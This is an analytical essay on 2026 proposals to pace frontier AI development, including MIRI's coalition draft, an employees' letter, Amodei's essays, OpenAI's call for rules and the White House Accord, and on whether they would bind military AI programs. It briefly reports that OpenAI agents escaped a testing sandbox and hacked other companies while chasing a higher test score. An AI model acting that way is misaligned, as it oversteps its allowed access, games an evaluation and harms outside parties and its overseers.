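MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published six days after the agreement, compares it to a defensive military coalition, in which rivals unite to defeat an urgent common threat. Its examples include the Western powers and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. If the American and Chinese governments saw ASI as such a threat, they might accept burdens and intrusions they would otherwise never consider.

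Nuclear non-proliferation keeps dangerous technology away from new owners, but the MIRI draft would stop superpowers as well. The draft also differs from deterrence, the basis of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan for mutual sabotage. MIRI argues that some powerful actors want ASI so badly that threats will not stop them, so the coalition has to make it impossible for them to build it.

This description is more attractive to armed forces than arms control because they would be defending their countries against ASI, by finding hidden clusters and destroying them if necessary, as well as accepting limits themselves. It also explains why the draft relies so heavily on intelligence services and permits the use of force.

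MIRI concedes that critics could question whether the threat is clear, external or possible to defeat. With state programs, the threat might come from inside the coalition. Hitler's army was plainly the enemy of both Churchill and Stalin, but the Pentagon might see an American ASI project as a weapon while Beijing sees it as the enemy. If the coalition's members disagree about this, they no longer have the common threat that held them together.

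The wartime alliances also show that fighting a common enemy does not end secret military work or rivalry between allies. In January 1941, Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army while both sides were at war with Japan. The United States built the atomic bomb while allied with the Soviet Union and tried to keep the project secret from Stalin, whose spies had already found out about it.

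## Pacing plans from companies and governments in 2026

In 2026, many of the people asking for slower AI development worked for AI companies, and an accident that summer gave them a new reason to ask. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training.

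Four texts on slowing AI development or tightening safety came out between July and September: an employees' letter, an essay by the head of Anthropic, a call from OpenAI for national rules, and an accord signed at the White House. All four are much less demanding than the MIRI draft, and none places an immediate duty on a government's own AI program.

### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter came out on 28 July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. It is not binding, and its only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier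 Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that it calls for preparation, not a change of pace now.

The signatories wrote that each company "and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they saw states as competitors. They did not mention armies or AI that governments develop themselves. Their subject was "automated AI development," meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI, which is narrower than training in general. At the imagined air base, the ministry's own engineers do that research, so a tool for pacing automated research might not detect their training run, however large.

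Some signatories went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted countries to coordinate in a way that each could verify. Neither comment distinguishes companies from armies, though a ban on AI development would ordinarily apply to both.

Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too soft. He said its phrase "emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to future AI that replaces humanity, so readers and signatories could each interpret it as they liked. He also doubted that security measures would help once AI began improving itself in earnest. The ambiguity matters for state programs because a well-guarded military site would address only the worry about today's security failures. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate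 and worth it for the signatures.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier written that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would simply keep going, because the technology had such economic and military value. By September he had become convinced that the companies must slow down anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was now speeding up the development of AI, and a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

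1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

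The first two steps bind only companies, so a defence ministry could keep training its own model while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down together. The third step would have governments accept limits, but Amodei's outline of it does not mention their armed forces.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express opinion column on the essay, gives more detail on what those limits might be. It describes four rising levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei's model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which Washington and Moscow capped their missiles. Those missiles belonged to the two countries' armed forces, so an agreement that closely followed SALT would have to bind states. It would be odd if it left out the programs that most worried the other side.

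The columnist objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure how fast AI is improving, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. The columnist also cites the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all went on developing warheads by testing underground. A pacing agreement could easily leave a similar gap, with evaluators in the companies' offices but none in the classified data centres.

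Amodei's evaluators would partly address this, since people inside a facility can see things that satellites miss. But he proposed them for companies. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to admit someone those rivals trusted, and the MIRI draft shows that armed forces would attach many conditions to such access.

His second and third steps are also in tension. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", and reports that he thought a global agreement to pause was unlikely. The lead is supposed to give the democracies time to be careful, but Beijing has little reason to believe that, particularly if the Pentagon can use what the leading companies build. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times,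 a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He began from the idea that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". This applies to a ministry's engineers as much as to his own, which is a good reason to write rules for both. thezvi noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented his principles as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws.

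### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the company's request for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the request to the incidents in which models from several developers had broken into outside systems during tests.

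The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". Read literally, that could include a national weapons laboratory. But Lehane contrasts this group with startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, which are distinctions within an industry. He never mentions AI that a government develops for itself, so his proposal counts as silent under the definitions used here.

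The requirements would depend on a model's capabilities, which a ministry can keep secret. Lehane's call for independent assessors, preferably working under federal standards for handling "highly sensitive information", might help. An assessor with a security clearance could examine a military model without publishing anything about it, but Congress would still have to give the assessor that job.

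He also asked governments to agree on shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI promised to slow or stop developing systems it could not make safe, and said it had done so before. A government that agreed to these standards for its companies could still decide privately whether its own laboratory had met them.

In the meantime, Lehane endorsed four California bills on organisations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. As he describes them, none would limit the size of the models anyone may train, so they don't address how such limits would apply to government programs. He wrote that several serious proposals were being developed in Congress but did not describe their terms.

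### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The longer extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) set out four layers of control at each company:

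- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors.

None of these four layers slows anyone down, since a company could meet them all while training the largest model in history. Trump's signature does not extend them to the US military, because the duty falls on "every company" and requires a committee of the board of directors, which a defence ministry does not have.

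The companies also pledge that their models will not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". That wording covers accidents like OpenAI's, but it does not cover an army that buys a model to break into an enemy's networks, because the army intends the hacking.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. This could confuse any debate about prohibiting superintelligence, because the new American usage can include software already in use at a tax office.

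| | Employees' letter | Amodei's three steps | OpenAI's national rules | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | No one; a request to the US government | Companies first, governments at the third step | A "handful" of laboratories | Companies, voluntarily |
| What sets off the duty | Automated AI development | Rate of progress and safety | Capability | Training or deploying frontier models |
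| State or military programs | Not mentioned | Not named | Not mentioned | No duty in the four layers |
| Sanctioned project | None | None | None | None |
| Access to military sites | None | None promised | None promised | None in the four layers |
| Slows development | Not yet | Yes | If a safety bar requires it | No |

### Models for defence customers

Armed forces buy AI from companies that might slow its development. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* described a contract worth up to $200 million between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense for frontier AI in national security. Anthropic's model Claude was also running on classified networks through partners that included Palantir, a data analysis company, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

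If Anthropic took longer over its next general model, its defence customers would have to wait too, and none of the four texts gives them earlier access. In this respect, pacing would affect the military more than the wording suggests, as long as the military depends on commercial models.

A slowdown has less effect on a ministry that already holds a model's weights, because the ministry can train them further on secret data. An evaluator embedded at the company would probably not have the clearance to observe that training. The effect could also be small if companies keep building at full speed and only delay public release, since a defence customer with early access might lose no time.

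A company that limits military use of its technology can lose the military as a customer. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The dispute concerned the use of finished models, but a company that slowed its training while competitors did not would risk losing business in the same way.

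This is a fair argument for Amodei's second step, under which the companies would slow down together and the Pentagon would have no faster American supplier. The companies might need the government's permission, because competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back products. The essay calls for a waiver, so the government would decide whether to allow an agreement that doesn't cover its own program.

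### Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The United States said both sides had agreed to the new term. In a statement a day later, China referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term.

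The difference over the name matters less than what the two governments will discuss. A channel for incidents or a dialogue could include military programs or leave them out, and either could be useful without limiting any training. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement covered military weapons but did not reduce their number.

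An AI version would be worth having if it worked the same way. Suppose an agent escaped from the air base and attacked a foreign power station. Quickly admitting the accident might prevent retaliation, but the ministry would have to reveal a program that it may have kept secret, and a channel meant only for companies' accidents would give it no reason to do so. Such lines also depend on someone answering, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

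The United States and China have discussed military AI before. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which limits how militaries use AI but not which AI systems they train.

Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and the New Indian Express column reports that he called fear of AI a hoax. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In these quotes, neither man specifically defends government programs. But anyone who accepts their argument will find it strongest for the Pentagon, because defeat is much clearer in war than in a market.

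Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a formal treaty was a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expected a deadly AI accident to bring Trump and Xi to a direct deal instead, but warned that nobody yet had the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped. The need for ratification is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the 1972 SALT agreement on offensive missiles was not a treaty in the American constitutional sense, and Congress approved it by joint resolution. The verification problem is harder to solve, and it is more serious for an army than for a company.

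### Is slowing the companies a useful first step?

The best evidence for this is how defence departments get their AI. If Livermore uses a company's model despite having some of the world's largest computers, then the companies have something that even a weapons laboratory cannot easily make for itself. The Anthropic contract also supports this. At the chip price MIRI used, the contract's full $200 million would buy about 6,400 H100s, slightly more than the air base has. That is enough to train a respectable model but not a frontier one.

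Companies can also stop quickly when they want to, as OpenAI did after the July incident. A slowdown would not necessarily give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The estimate concerns companies, but a Chinese military laboratory that relied on the same American advances would presumably slow down as well.

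*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a response to the employees' letter by Fist, Khan and colleagues, offers a gentler first step. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The list also includes better verification technology and diplomacy, which any later agreement between states would need. The researchers were not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they chose measures that would be worthwhile even without it.

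The opposite worry is that work will move to the state, a gap that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang saw in plans that exclude governments. A model of two competitors from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in the New Indian Express column, helps to show when this might happen. It considers how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether there is a prize at all. The model produces four possible situations: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

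The model is about rivals such as the United States and China, but the last situation also fits companies that have slowed down and a ministry that has not. According to the column, restricting the laggard's chips does not end that situation, which ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging. On that view, stopping the ministry requires convincing its generals that they could not control the system either. Trump's and Bessent's remarks make this harder because they make the prize look as large as possible.

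However, a ministry and a company in the same country are not really rivals. The ministry could take over the company's staff and computers, but it can also buy the company's models, so it has less need for a program of its own while companies keep supplying them.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states will take control of frontier AI as they did with tanks and missiles. He points to American officials who are considering restricting open models, limiting access to trusted groups, and moving control of AI policy towards intelligence agencies. These are signs of more state power over the companies' work, but none involves a ministry taking over training that a company had stopped. The pressure he describes comes from the dangers of the technology, whether or not companies pace their work. The companies also have not yet slowed down together, or for long enough, to leave a ministry much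 to take over.

The case for starting with companies gets weaker the longer the slowdown lasts, as with the six-month pause proposed in 2023. If a government had meanwhile taken control of who may use the best models, for the security reasons Leicht describes, it would already have much of what it needed to continue the work itself.
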